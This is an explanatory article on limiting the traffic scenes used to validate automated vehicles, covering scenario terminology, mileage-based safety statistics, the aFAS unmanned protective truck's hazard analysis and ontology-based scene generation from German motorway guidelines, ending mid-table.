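# Limiting the number of traffic scenes used to validate automated vehicles: operating domains, road guidelines and expert knowledge

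## Why the number of traffic scenes grows so fast

Validating an automated vehicle means gathering evidence that it will drive safely without human supervision in the conditions it will meet. Developers gather this evidence on public roads, on test tracks and in simulation. In scenario-based testing, they write a catalogue of difficult traffic scenes and short sequences of events, then run the vehicle or its software against the catalogue instead of waiting for such traffic to occur. The catalogue must be short enough to run but complete enough to trust. Even a short stretch of motorway with a few cars allows more combinations than a laboratory could test, so engineers exclude most of them, and the value of the evidence depends on how they choose which to exclude.

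### Scenes, situations and scenarios

In *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (2015), Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues compared existing definitions of these terms and found many of them vague or contradictory. They defined a scene as a snapshot containing the scenery (everything that stays in place, such as lanes, signs and barriers, and also weather and light), the dynamic elements (whatever moves or could move), the state and abilities of each participant, and the relations among them all. They rejected an older proposal that let a scene last several seconds, for instance through a whole overtaking manoeuvre, because it is hard to say when such a scene ends and the next begins. Snapshots also have the advantage that they can be counted.

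A scene is a traffic situation at one instant, such as an automated car driving in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway towards the tail of a slow-moving jam. In this example, the motorway bends, it is a rainy summer day, and signs on both sides limit speed to 100 km/h.

The situation is narrower than the scene and includes only what the automated car has to take into account in choosing its next action, given its route. A lorry in the right-hand lane matters much more if the car is leaving at the next exit than if it is staying in its lane. In the 2015 paper's example, a cyclist is riding on a physically separated lane beside a road. The cyclist is part of the situation for a car about to turn right across that lane, but not for a car going straight on. The scene contains the cyclist in both cases, so one catalogue of scenes can serve many vehicles with different routes.

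A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, starting from an initial scene and linked by actions and events. Here the car approaches the jam, brakes and joins the queue. Ulbrich and colleagues describe all the possible futures of an initial scene as a tree, in which a scenario is one path. A test case is a scenario with pass/fail criteria, a definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the standard ISO/PAS 21448.

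A scene can be complete and certain only in simulation. A real vehicle has incomplete and partly incorrect information about its surroundings, and may classify a statue as a stationary pedestrian. A list of possible states of the world does not specify how a camera or radar will detect each one, so sensor errors add variation beyond any count of scenes.

### The same scenario in words, ranges and exact values

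*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three types of scenario by level of detail. A functional scenario describes the events in words. A logical scenario describes them with parameters, each with a range of values, and sometimes adds a probability distribution or a condition that relates parameters to each other (an overtaking car must be faster than the one it overtakes). A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter.

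The levels answer to contradictory needs within ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics. Experts who discuss hazards need ordinary language, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges, and a simulator can run only exact values. The motorway example comes from the German paper that introduced the levels, Bagschik, Menzel and colleagues, in *Szenarien für Entwicklung, Absicherung und Test von automatisierten Fahrzeugen*, who wrote it out at all three:

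| Functional scenario | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Three-lane motorway | Lane width 2.3–3.5 m | 3.2 m |
| Bend | Radius 0.6–0.9 km | 0.7 km |
| Signs limiting speed to 100 km/h | Position 0–200 m | 150 m |
| Tail of a jam ahead | Position 10–200 m | 40 m |
| Jam moving slowly | Speed 0–30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Automated car approaching in the middle lane | Gap 50–300 m | 200 m |
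| Its speed | 80–130 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Summer | Temperature 10–40 °C | 20 °C |
| Rain | Droplet size 20–100 µm | 30 µm |

The concrete scenario on the right is easy. The car closes on the jam at 70 km/h from 200 m away, and braking at about 1 m/s² is enough to match the jam's speed in time. But the ranges in the middle column also allow a car travelling at 130 km/h, 50 m behind a jam that has stopped. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 13 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on a dry road. A one-sentence description can therefore cover everything from gentle braking to an unavoidable crash, so a developer who reports having tested "approaching a jam in rain" tells readers little about how difficult the tests were.

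### What the system is for, and where it drives

The choice of scenes for the catalogue depends first on the functional description, in which the developer states what the system does, in which modes and within which limits. The ISO 26262 term for this description is "item definition". According to Menzel and colleagues, it covers the functional concept, the system's boundaries, its operating environment, the legal requirements and its dependence on other systems.

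Part of that statement is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the developers designed the system to work in. For a motorway pilot, these might be motorways with at least two lanes in each direction, speeds up to 130 km/h, and no more than moderate rain. The operational domain is the set of conditions that actually occur where the vehicle drives. ISO's definition is looser and also allows the term for artificial test conditions. Standards bodies have since developed computer-readable formats for both kinds of domain. A cloudburst over the bend is outside this pilot's ODD because the rain is too heavy, but inside its operational domain because such rain occurs where the vehicle drives.

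The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) requires a driving system to detect whether it is still within its ODD, and its developer to plan what happens when it leaves. The test catalogue therefore needs to include scenes on the boundary, such as the first minute of the cloudburst, even though the designers never meant the vehicle to drive through the storm.

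### Why distance alone does not prove safety

Developers could test automated vehicles by driving them in traffic instead of using catalogues of scenes. Manufacturers already release ordinary cars after a limited amount of test driving. The engineers Wachenfeld and Winner argue that this works because the tests need only show that a driver can control the car in a sample of situations, and the driving licence is evidence that the driver can handle the rest. Without a driver, there is no such evidence for the untested situations, and the only measure Wachenfeld and Winner know of is the accident record.

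Wachenfeld and Winner calculated how far an automated vehicle would have to drive in Germany to show by test distance that it is safe. *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2017) refers to this calculation in arguing for systematic scene catalogues. In 2012 the German police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion km of driving, or one every 210 million km. Wachenfeld and Winner treat such accidents as independent random events that follow a Poisson distribution. If *s* is the test distance and *d* the vehicle's true average distance between fatal accidents, the expected number of accidents is λ = *s*/*d*, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ).

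With one fatal accident every 210 million km on average, a vehicle exactly as safe as the average has about a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of driving three times that distance without one. A test without a fatal accident must therefore cover about 630 million km before luck becomes an implausible explanation. Wachenfeld and Winner calculate that a vehicle twice as safe as the average needs a test of 2.1 billion km, ten times the average interval, to have an even chance of passing, with about five fatal accidents likely along the way. On motorways, the distance rises to 6.62 billion km because fatal accidents are rarer there (one per 662 million km). Wachenfeld and Winner state that they chose these assumptions freely, and the calculation shows the scale of the problem but is not a procedure for approving vehicles.

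The better-known estimate comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. It uses the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This is again about three times the average distance between deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

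Their often-quoted figure of 11 billion miles answers a harder question: how far must a fleet drive to show that it is safer than people, if it really is 20% safer? The formula is

n = λₐ · ((z₁ + z₂) / (λₕ − λₐ))²

where λₕ is the human rate (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile) and λₐ the fleet's assumed rate (0.872 × 10⁻⁸). The value z₁ = 1.645 stands for 95% confidence, and z₂ = 0.842 for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance that the test detects a difference which exists. The result is about 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the same hundred cars. It is sensitive to each assumption. With 50% power it drops to 5 billion, and for a fleet only 5% safer than people it climbs to 215 billion. It also concerns deaths alone. To show a 20% improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, and in reported crashes 65 million.

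*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo relied on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little at 11 billion miles, because the fleet would have had about 99 deaths and Kalra and Paddock consider the approximation valid above 30. The objection is stronger for very safe vehicles. For a fleet 50% safer than human drivers, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, with only six deaths. The objection does not apply to Wachenfeld and Winner, who used the Poisson distribution directly.

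When RAND published its estimates, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports over 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. That distance is well above RAND's figure for injuries but only a little over 2% of the 11 billion miles for deaths, though a fleet more than 20% safer than human drivers would need fewer miles. Waymo's safety pages compare injury and airbag crashes, and show separate results only for cities where it has driven enough miles. Distance is now good evidence about a service already on the road, but it still cannot establish that a new vehicle is ready for release.

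Test mileage also cannot easily show that a new version of the software is safe. Each of these calculations estimates the failure rate of one unchanging vehicle. Changing the software may change that rate, and the earlier miles were driven with the old version. Wachenfeld and Winner and the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association both call for repeating the distance after any change to the system. *Driving to safety*, the journal version of the RAND study, observes that developers will improve a vehicle during a test lasting years, which may increase the required distance further. A full restart is probably excessive after a trivial fix, because some of the earlier evidence should still apply, but mileage alone cannot show how much.

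The association also objects that a long drive produces a rate of failures or interventions but doesn't ensure that the vehicle encountered every condition that matters. For choosing scenes, this objection is more important than the previous one. A catalogue of scenes doesn't provide a statistical estimate, but an outsider can inspect it and run it again the same week on new software.

### Counting scenes on nine positions

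A greatly simplified motorway gives an idea of how long the list would be. Each of its three lanes is divided into three positions, so a vehicle can be in one of nine places. Each vehicle performs one of six manoeuvres: follow, approach, fall back, change lane to the left, change lane to the right, or start from standstill. Bagschik and colleagues used this grid and these manoeuvres in their first evaluation.

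Let P be the number of positions, n the number of vehicles, t the number of vehicle classes and m the number of manoeuvres. There are C(P,n) ways to choose which positions hold a vehicle, and each vehicle then has t·m combinations of class and manoeuvre. The number of scenes is at most

C(P,n) · (t·m)ⁿ

With cars only (t = 1), P = 9 and m = 6, this gives:

| Cars | Choices of positions | Combinations of manoeuvres | Scenes at most |
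|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 1,296 |
| 3 | 84 | 216 | 18,144 |
| 4 | 126 | 1,296 | 163,296 |

The figures are upper bounds because they include nonsensical scenes. A car in the left-hand lane cannot change lane to the left, and a car in the right-hand lane cannot change lane to the right, which removes 6 of the 54 single-car scenes. With more cars, each car's manoeuvre limits what the others can do, so the proportion of nonsensical scenes rises. Bagschik and colleagues' rules left 1,016 scenes in the three-car case.

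The formula undercounts in one respect, because it treats all cars as interchangeable. A scene with the blue car behind the yellow one counts as the same scene if the two cars are swapped. That is sensible for describing traffic, but a tester has to specify which car is automated, which multiplies the count by up to n, the number of cars. The 18,144 scenes with three cars become 54,432.

Real traffic does not fix the number of vehicles in advance. To count every possible occupancy from an empty road to a full one, observe that each position is either empty or holds one of t·m kinds of vehicle, which makes 1 + t·m possible states. The total over all positions is

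(1 + t·m)^P

With cars alone, there are 7⁹ possible scenes, or about 40 million. Including trucks as a second class raises the number to 13⁹, or about 10.6 billion. Adding a fourth lane with three more positions raises the cars-only figure to 13.8 billion, because each added position multiplies the total by seven. The number of positions is the exponent, so representing the road in a slightly larger or finer way adds many more scenes than including one extra manoeuvre.

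The scenes counted so far all take place on one road in one kind of weather. Bagschik and colleagues obtained 652 layouts for German motorways of two to four lanes by combining road types and traffic rules. If each layout allowed as many three-car scenes as the toy road, the upper bound would be 11.8 million, and three kinds of weather would raise it to 35 million. The number grows further when scenes develop over time. If three cars each choose one of six manoeuvres at five successive moments, a single starting arrangement can develop in 216⁵ ways, about 470 billion. Most of these sequences are absurd, but someone has to write the rules for identifying them.

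Positions and manoeuvres have been discrete so far. Replacing them with distances in metres and speeds makes the ranges continuous, and Menzel and colleagues note that a logical scenario with continuous ranges yields infinitely many concrete ones. The number becomes finite again only when the values are grouped. The jam scenario has nine parameters. Three representative values for each give 3⁹ = 19,683 concrete scenarios, five give nearly two million, and ten give a billion. At one minute per scenario, one simulator would need more than three and a half years to run the five-value version of this single functional scenario.

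### Three ways to shorten the list

Engineers cut the list by three operations, which are easy to confuse because each makes the catalogue smaller.

**Excluding impossible scenes** removes combinations that cannot occur, such as a change to a lane that does not exist. This step relies only on facts about geometry and physics, which anyone can check, and not on judgements about risk. The assumed facts may still be wrong, or the model too coarse. For example, vehicles have no dimensions in the grid used by Bagschik and colleagues, so it cannot represent two motorcycles riding alongside one truck, which can happen on a real road.

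The same researchers remove invalid combinations and also forbidden ones, such as a truck overtaking where the law does not allow it. Truck drivers can still do this, so removing the scene means judging that it is rare, harmless or someone else's responsibility. Similarly, Bagschik and colleagues would count two cars moving into the same gap as invalid in a catalogue of normal driving, but could generate that scene for a catalogue of critical scenes.

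**Excluding irrelevant scenes** removes combinations that can occur somewhere but do not concern this system. In an example from Menzel and colleagues, a pilot for parking garages may need no vocabulary for weather. Developers base such exclusions on the functional description and the ODD. These are judgements about risk, because developers assume that the vehicle will stay within its limits and that the omitted element will not affect it. Weather can still matter in a garage, for example, when rainwater carried in on other cars' tyres makes the floor slippery. Bagschik and colleagues ask developers to record which elements they have declared irrelevant, so that others can trace and dispute the decision.

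**Sampling** selects a subset of what remains to represent the whole. Menzel and colleagues cite three techniques for it. Equivalence classes group values that should produce the same behaviour, for instance speeds below the 100 km/h limit in one group and speeds above it in another. Boundary value analysis picks values at the edges of the groups, here 80, 100 and 130 km/h. Combinatorial methods choose tests so that, for example, every pair of values occurs together at least once.

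For nine parameters with three values each, 27 well-chosen tests include every pair of values, while testing all combinations takes 19,683. A developer who ran the 27 tests could report full coverage, meaning that the tests include the whole of a stated set, in this case the set of pairs. But the tests could still miss the one combination of a short gap, a high speed and a standing jam. Covering every pair therefore cannot establish that a catalogue is complete, meaning that it omits nothing that matters in the real operational domain. Menzel and colleagues concede that these techniques generate tests systematically but provide no way to determine a meaningful coverage.

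## An unmanned truck on the hard shoulder: the system's function as a filter

When road workers mow the verge or sweep the hard shoulder of a German motorway, a protective truck follows to shield them from traffic coming up behind. According to TU Braunschweig's *EFS Jahresbericht 2018*, its driver is about 13 times as likely to be in an accident as workers in other occupations. From August 2014 to July 2018, a German project called aFAS developed a protective truck that could work with nobody in the cab. The truck maker MAN led the consortium, which also included three suppliers, two universities, the Hesse road authority and the Federal Highway Research Institute.

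The truck had one task on one kind of road, which makes it a manageable first case. The road authority Hessen Mobil calls the scenario "simple" in its slides *Automatisch fahrerlos fahrendes Absperrfahrzeug* (2018), because the work is mostly at the edge of the road and only maintenance crews use the truck. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2016), Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues published how many scenes they generated and how many each rule removed. They compiled the scenes for the hazard analysis and risk assessment that ISO 26262 requires, not yet as a list of tests. In this analysis, engineers look for ways the system could hurt someone before it is designed in detail.

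### Four modes and a speed limit

The functional description gives the truck four operating modes:

| Mode | What the truck does | Gap to the lead vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | A road worker drives it like any other truck, for instance to the site | None specified |
| Safe Halt | It stops as quickly as it can, or stands still. Automated driving starts from this mode and returns to it after a failure | None specified |
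| Follow Mode | It follows the lead vehicle along the hard shoulder (the main mode) | About 100 m |
| Coupled Mode | It passes entry and exit lanes close behind the lead vehicle, which transmits its own motion by radio | About 10 m |

The short gap in Coupled Mode keeps other vehicles from merging between the two trucks. In all three automated modes the truck drives at no more than 10 km/h.

The consortium originally wanted the unmanned truck to be able to use the right-hand lane to drive around obstacles on the hard shoulder. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) report in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* that the partners dropped this plan because it was too difficult for the project's resources. This removed every scene in which the truck deliberately pulls out into motorway traffic, but scenes with obstacles remain because the truck now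 has to stop for them. The truck can also still enter the right-hand lane by mistake, and such scenes received some of the highest risk ratings in the later analysis.

### From skills to malfunctions

ISO 26262 calls for developers to identify hazardous events systematically and suggests brainstorming, checklists, experience with earlier products, field studies and failure mode and effects analysis. Bagschik and colleagues found none of these sufficient because there was no earlier unmanned truck to learn from, failure mode analysis needs a detailed design, and unstructured brainstorming could not cover so many situations. They instead built each event from an operating mode, a function with a specific malfunction, and a scene, and used a database to generate the combinations.

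The functions come from a skill graph, a diagram of the activities the truck must perform and how they depend on one another. The truck's overall task is at the top, with skills such as following the lead vehicle and switching modes below it. Arrows lead down through planning and perception to the sensors, and through steering and braking to the actuators. For example, the skill "select relevant object" depends on perceiving both objects and the edges of the hard shoulder, because the truck must know whether an object is in its path. The graph describes what the truck has to do without specifying how the software will do it, so engineers can draw it from the functional description alone.

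To find malfunctions, Bagschik and colleagues adapted the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the early 1970s. In a HAZOP, a team combines a component, one of its parameters and a guide word, such as "valve", "flow" and "too much", and asks what would happen. The standard guide words do not fit driving, so the researchers chose new ones for each type of skill:

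- **Perception:** no, nonexistent, erroneous, too large, too small.
- **Planning:** not relevant, relevant object not considered, conflicting, physically not possible.
- **Action:** absent, wrong, unattended, too large, too small.

Combining the skill "plan trajectory", the parameter "turn rate" and the guide word "physically not possible" gives a malfunction in which the truck plans a bend it cannot drive. The method produced 37 malfunctions across 16 functions. It is more systematic than brainstorming, but people still choose the skills, parameters and guide words, so the database cannot contain a malfunction that these terms do not express. Bagschik and colleagues expected a vehicle with a wider range of functions to need more detailed categories.

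### From 21,312 events to 750

The scenes were deliberately coarse. The edges of the hard shoulder could be solid lines, dashed lines, guardrails or turf. Road width, curvature and weather were each valid (within the truck's limits) or invalid. The shoulder could contain no object, a solid object such as a car, or a vulnerable one such as a person. The truck was standing still or driving at 10 or 80 km/h. Traffic in the next lane was always moving, with no limit on its speed.

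Bagschik and colleagues report 145 scenes, of which they classified 108 as relevant because at most one feature was outside the truck's limits. They also report 5,328 events for each mode, which equals 144 × 37. The database therefore evidently combined 144 scenes with the 37 malfunctions, and the figure of 145 may be a slip. The figure of 108 is harder to reproduce. Three kinds of object, three driving states and three features with two values each give 72 combinations, and two layouts of the road edges would double this to 144. But only 72 of those would have at most one feature outside the limits. The researchers may have merged features or omitted some combinations, but their description is not detailed enough to rebuild the catalogue.

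Over four modes, 5,328 events become 21,312. The database then applied four rules:

| | Manual | Safe Halt | Follow | Coupled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events generated | 5,328 | 5,328 | 5,328 | 5,328 | 21,312 |
| Removed: truck does not perform the function in this mode | 2,592 | 864 | 0 | 648 | 4,104 |
| Removed: more than one failure | 864 | 720 | 1,296 | 864 | 3,744 |
| Removed: malfunction does not fit the scene | 1,331 | 666 | 666 | 666 | 3,329 |
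| Removed: scene does not occur in this mode | 0 | 2,664 | 2,664 | 2,664 | 7,992 |
| Removed: no reason listed | 168 | 70 | 325 | 118 | 681 |
| Left for the experts | 373 | 344 | 377 | 368 | 1,462 |
| Judged hazardous | 238 | 105 | 170 | 237 | 750 |

The 681 in the row of unexplained removals is the 19,850 removed events minus the 19,169 that the four rules account for. Bagschik and colleagues call the four rules the major factors, so there may have been smaller ones that they did not list.

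Most of the reduction follows from the truck's intended function. In Manual Mode a person perceives and plans, so malfunctions of those skills are excluded. In Safe Halt and Coupled Mode the truck does not perceive lane boundaries, and in Safe Halt it does not perceive objects either. The largest group of removed events, 7,992, has the truck driving at 80 km/h in an automated mode. Together, the rules about functions and modes removed 12,096 events, or 61% of the total reduction. Only 3,329 events were impossible or meaningless in themselves, because the malfunction did not fit the scene.

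A team of experts assessed the remaining 1,462 events by hand and judged about half of them hazardous.

### One event kept, one discarded

Bagschik and colleagues describe one hazardous event in full. The truck is driving at 10 km/h in Follow Mode, with a solid line on its left and turf on its right. Curvature, width and weather are within its limits, and traffic is moving in the next lane. A person or an animal is on the hard shoulder. The function "select relevant object" fails, so the truck does not take the person or animal into account.

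This event passes all four rules. The truck selects relevant objects in Follow Mode. There is only one failure, because everything else is within limits. The malfunction makes sense because there is an object to overlook. The speed of 10 km/h is permitted in this mode. The experts judged the event hazardous because the truck would injure the person or animal if it did not stop.

If the hard shoulder is empty and everything else stays the same, the database discards the event because there is no object for the truck to overlook. The function is still active and the speed is still permitted. The database had no information about what "object" or "overlook" means, so it generated this event along with all the others, and someone had to write a rule to remove it.

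### Events that can occur but are not in the catalogue

The rule against multiple failures also removes events that can happen. Suppose the person is on the hard shoulder, the truck overlooks them, and it is raining too heavily for the truck's limits. Bagschik and colleagues count leaving the system's limits as a failure, so this event has two and the database drops it. They cite ISO 26262 as the reason for considering only single failures.

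The usual argument for this approach, that two rare, independent failures hardly ever coincide, does not apply here because heavy rain can cause a sensor to miss a person, so the two failures are not independent. The catalogue does include bad weather without a malfunction, and some experts assessing that event might think of the overlooked person, but others might not.

Including multiple failures would make the catalogue much longer. The 37 malfunctions form 666 pairs, which would give 383,616 events across 144 scenes and four modes before filtering. A developer could instead add only the pairs with a plausible common cause, such as rain and a missed object, though choosing them would again require expert judgement.

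The speed rule has a similar weakness. It holds only if the truck's software keeps every automated mode inactive at 80 km/h, and software can fail. In the first entry of Stolte and colleagues' hazard analysis, for example, a worker is driving the truck in a convoy at up to 90 km/h when it switches to Safe Halt by mistake and brakes at 4 m/s², and the vehicle behind runs into it. The 2016 database discards every scene with Safe Halt at 80 km/h, so it can represent this hazard only if someone has listed the unintended mode change as a malfunction in Manual Mode. Stolte and colleagues also treat exceeding the speed limit for automated driving as a hazard, with its own safety goal.

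### Why more detail can make a risk look smaller

Developers following ISO 26262 rate each hazardous event on severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is how often the vehicle is in the scene, and controllability is how well people can still avoid the harm. With nobody in the truck, those people are the other road users. The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. A rating of QM, below A, means ordinary quality management is enough.

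Bagschik and colleagues warn that very detailed scenes can distort this assessment, because each added detail makes a scene less probable. For example, a failure might cause severe injuries (S2) in a scene where most other drivers could avoid the crash (C2). If the truck spends 12% of its operating time in this scene, exposure is E4 and the result is ASIL B. But if an analyst divides the scene into fifteen equally common variants by weather, light and curvature, each takes up only 0.8% of the time, so exposure falls to E2 and every variant is rated QM. The truck spends as much time in danger as before, but the analysis no longer requires any special safety measures.

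This is why the researchers chose two or three values for most features. But coarse scenes can hide differences in risk, as an entry in the 2017 analysis shows. In that entry, the truck fails to stop in Safe Halt while a person is standing between it and a broken-down car. Stolte and colleagues rate this S2 because the truck is slow, E2 because obstacles appear on the hard shoulder only about once a week, and C1 because the person can easily step aside, which together give QM. Someone lying injured on the hard shoulder could not step aside, and with the worst controllability rating (C3) the same entry would be ASIL A. The 2016 catalogue does not separate the two cases because it has a single category for vulnerable objects.

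Dividing a scene can also be justified. One of the consortium's first safety goals was that the truck must not cross the markings of the hard shoulder, which initially led to high ratings for perception, control software and actuators. The experts then separated steering faults beyond the specified angle from faults within it, and added a second goal, rated ASIL D, to limit the steering angle. With that limit, the truck would drift into the right-hand lane slowly enough for other drivers to react, so the original goal dropped to ASIL B. This lower rating depends on a new requirement that engineers have to meet, whereas in the example of the fifteen variants nothing about the truck has changed.

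### Knowledge hidden in exceptions

Bagschik and colleagues could not prove that their catalogue was complete and knew of no way to measure completeness. They planned to compare its hazards with those that a team of experts had identified, but experts overlook things too. Stolte and colleagues' analysis, which engineers from the consortium developed in a series of meetings, took several rounds even for this simple truck. The goal of keeping the anti-lock brakes working appeared only in a later round, although it was closely related to an earlier goal. They warn that relying on expert knowledge alone may lead to missed scenarios and unsafe systems. They note that the database produces a much longer list but that people still have to assess each event by hand.

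Many events on that list were also redundant. For example, the width of the road does not affect how the truck accelerates, so several events led to the same hazard with the same rating. Bagschik and colleagues proposed grouping such scenes into equivalence classes, but acknowledged it would be difficult to prove that no hazardous event was lost.

A year later, in their paper on generating scenes from an ontology (a machine-readable model of what exists in a domain and how it may be combined), Bagschik and colleagues criticised the database more sharply. It had no semantics, so many of the scenes it generated were physically impossible or unreasonable, and they concluded that the method would not scale to vehicles with more functions. They also found that the exceptions they made when combining the entries contained knowledge about the truck. The truck may use some modes only on certain parts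 of the hard shoulder, such as Coupled Mode beside entry and exit lanes. The researchers had taken this into account when generating the events but had not modelled it in the database.

A hidden exception may be correct, but it causes difficulty if the vehicle later changes or someone disputes the safety argument. A reviewer who sees only the finished catalogue cannot tell whether a scene was left out deliberately or by oversight. The reviewer could tell from the record of exclusions that Bagschik and colleagues ask developers to keep.

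A useful record of the speed rule would state that the database removed 2,664 events in each automated mode because the functional description limits the truck to 10 km/h. It would note that this depends on the speed limiter and on correct mode changes, list the entries that cover their failure, and identify who approved the exclusion. An engineer who later raised the limit would then know which events to restore. Such a record would probably also have revealed the inconsistencies in the published count. For example, the rule removed exactly half of the events in each automated mode, although only one of the three driving states was 80 km/h.

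### What became of the truck

The partners tested the truck on closed-off sections of motorway in Hesse in the second half of 2017 and in moving traffic from March 2018, according to *Follow me autonomously*, an article by MAN's parent company TRATON. Without validated models, they could not simulate the safety tests, so they ran them on a closed section of motorway and on the route for the final demonstration. On 20 June 2018 the truck drove with nobody in the cab along the hard shoulder of the busy A3 near Frankfurt airport.

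Someone in the lead vehicle supervised the truck and could stop it with an emergency button. TU Braunschweig reports that the project narrowly missed its goal of fully automated operation because the available sensors could not determine reliably enough where the truck was relative to the left-hand marking of the hard shoulder. The experts had identified the danger of crossing that marking in one of their first rounds, so the project did not fall short because a scene was missing from the catalogue. The inspection company TÜV Süd reviewed the safety concept for unsupervised driving, and the partners considered the concept suitable for public roads.

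When the project ended, MAN had not decided whether to put the truck into series production. Five years later, *Autonome Systeme für Straßenbetriebsdienste (AETAS BAB)* (Lüpges, Kleer and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Federal Highway Research Institute, still listed an unmanned protective vehicle as a subject for future research. Participants in the report's expert workshop expected it to improve safety and efficiency more than any of the other eight applications discussed, but road maintenance is too small a market for manufacturers to develop such a vehicle on their own. The version proposed in the report would also protect work in the traffic lanes. In Austria, the regulation on gesetzefinden.at allows developers to test automated protective vehicles on motorways and expressways at up to 20 km/h with a driver on board, and AustriaTech's *Testantrag nach AutomatFahrV* (2026) still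 lists this among the permitted types of test. Anyone adapting the aFAS catalogue to either case would have to reconsider the scenes excluded because the truck stayed on the hard shoulder or never exceeded 10 km/h.

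## Motorway scenes generated from road-building guidelines

In its automated modes, the unmanned truck stayed on the hard shoulder at 10 km/h, and those limits accounted for most of the reduction in scenes. A car that drives itself in every lane of a motorway has no such limits, so Bagschik and colleagues used the rules that restrict the road and its traffic. German rules limit how planners can combine lanes, hard shoulders and barriers, and where drivers may overtake. Bagschik and colleagues wrote such rules into an ontology and used a computer to generate the scenes they allow. A German-language sequel, *Wissensbasierte Szenariengenerierung für Betriebsszenarien auf deutschen Autobahnen*, extended the method from single scenes to short scenarios.

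An alternative is to extract scenes from recordings of real traffic. In *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (2019), Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues object that recordings contain only what the test car met and its sensors could detect. Recordings do not show how much of the operational design domain the car has yet to meet. A catalogue generated from rules lists what is possible but does not show how often any of it happens.

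### Concepts, instances and a reasoner

Bagschik and colleagues use a common definition of an ontology as "a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". In practice, it is a vocabulary with rules, written so that both people and programs can use it. One part, the terminological box, contains general concepts and how they relate, for example that a carriageway contains lanes and that cars and trucks are both vehicles. Each assertional box describes one scene using particular instances of those concepts, for example that lane 1 is to the right of lane 2 and that car 2 is in lane 1.

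A reasoner is a program that draws conclusions from the two boxes. If lane 1 is to the right of lane 2, the reasoner concludes that lane 2 is to the left of lane 1. It can also detect contradictory statements. For conclusions with several conditions, the researchers wrote if-then rules. For example, a car can change lane to the left if it has a neighbouring lane on its left and no vehicle is beside or ahead of it in that lane.

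Engineers had already used ontologies in automated cars to interpret instances that the sensors supplied. A reasoner inferred from them, for example, that the car had to give way. To generate scenes, a program works in the opposite direction, starting from the concepts and deriving every set of instances that fits them. Bagschik and colleagues knew of no earlier work that created scenes this way.

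### How a cross-section becomes a set of rules

The roads in the ontology come from the German guideline for designing motorways, FGSV's *Richtlinien für die Anlage von Autobahnen (RAA)* (2008), which is still current. FGSV is Germany's Road and Transportation Research Association. The English translation, FGSV's *RAA* (2011), defines a motorway as a dual-carriageway road with several lanes, no level crossings with other roads and no access to adjacent land. This definition is enough to exclude ordinary crossroads and driveways from the catalogue.

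The guideline sorts motorways into design classes and gives each class a few standard cross-sections (*Regelquerschnitte*, or RQ), numbered by their total width in metres. RQ 31 has two lanes in each direction, and planners use it for roughly 18,000 to 68,000 vehicles a day. According to *Regelquerschnitte beim Autobahnbau* (2022), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the lanes are 3.75 m wide, the edge strips 0.75 m, the hard shoulder 3 m and the central reservation 4 m. Each direction has two lanes, two edge strips and a hard shoulder, which total 12 m. Both directions and the central reservation make 28 m, and the verges add the other 3 m.

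RQ 36 has three lanes in each direction. A planning drawing for the A 45 motorway, Regierungspräsidium Gießen's *Straßenquerschnitt A 45* (2022), labels the lanes, hard shoulders, edge strips, markings and crash barriers of such a road. Most of these labels could serve directly as classes in an ontology. The other sources supply classes and constraints too:

| Source | Statement | Form in the ontology |
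|---|---|---|
| RAA | RQ 36 has three lanes in each direction | RQ 36 "consists of" exactly three lanes per direction |
| RAA | An RQ 31 road may have a barrier or an embankment | RQ 31 "has optional" barrier and embankment |
| Traffic code | Speed limits and overtaking bans may apply | Each traffic rule is a class of its own |
| Sign catalogue | Certain signs announce each traffic rule | Signs are subclasses of the rule, and if-then rules determine where they may stand |
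| Manoeuvre list | A car changes lane only if there is room | An if-then rule checks the neighbouring positions |

Without the exact numbers, the program would combine lanes and cross-sections freely and generate an RQ 31 road with four lanes in one direction. Experts still have to add links between the sources, such as the rule that separate speed limits for each lane require at least three lanes.

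The sources can also conflict. In *Richtlinien für die Anlage von Autobahnen (RAA)* (2010), Bavaria's interior ministry, the Bayerisches Staatsministerium des Innern, told its road authorities that the RAA covers construction and is not binding in traffic law. The traffic code and related regulations prevail wherever the RAA disagrees with them. The ministry's example is the line at the edge of the carriageway, which must always be 30 cm wide on motorways. Anyone who builds an ontology from several official documents therefore has to decide which takes precedence on each point, and should record that decision.

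### Five layers, later six

Bagschik and colleagues sorted this knowledge into five layers, adapted from a four-layer model by Schuldt, another Braunschweig researcher. In their example scene, two cars are driving on an RQ 31 road:

| Layer | Contents | Example scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Geometry and how sections connect | Two lanes and a hard shoulder |
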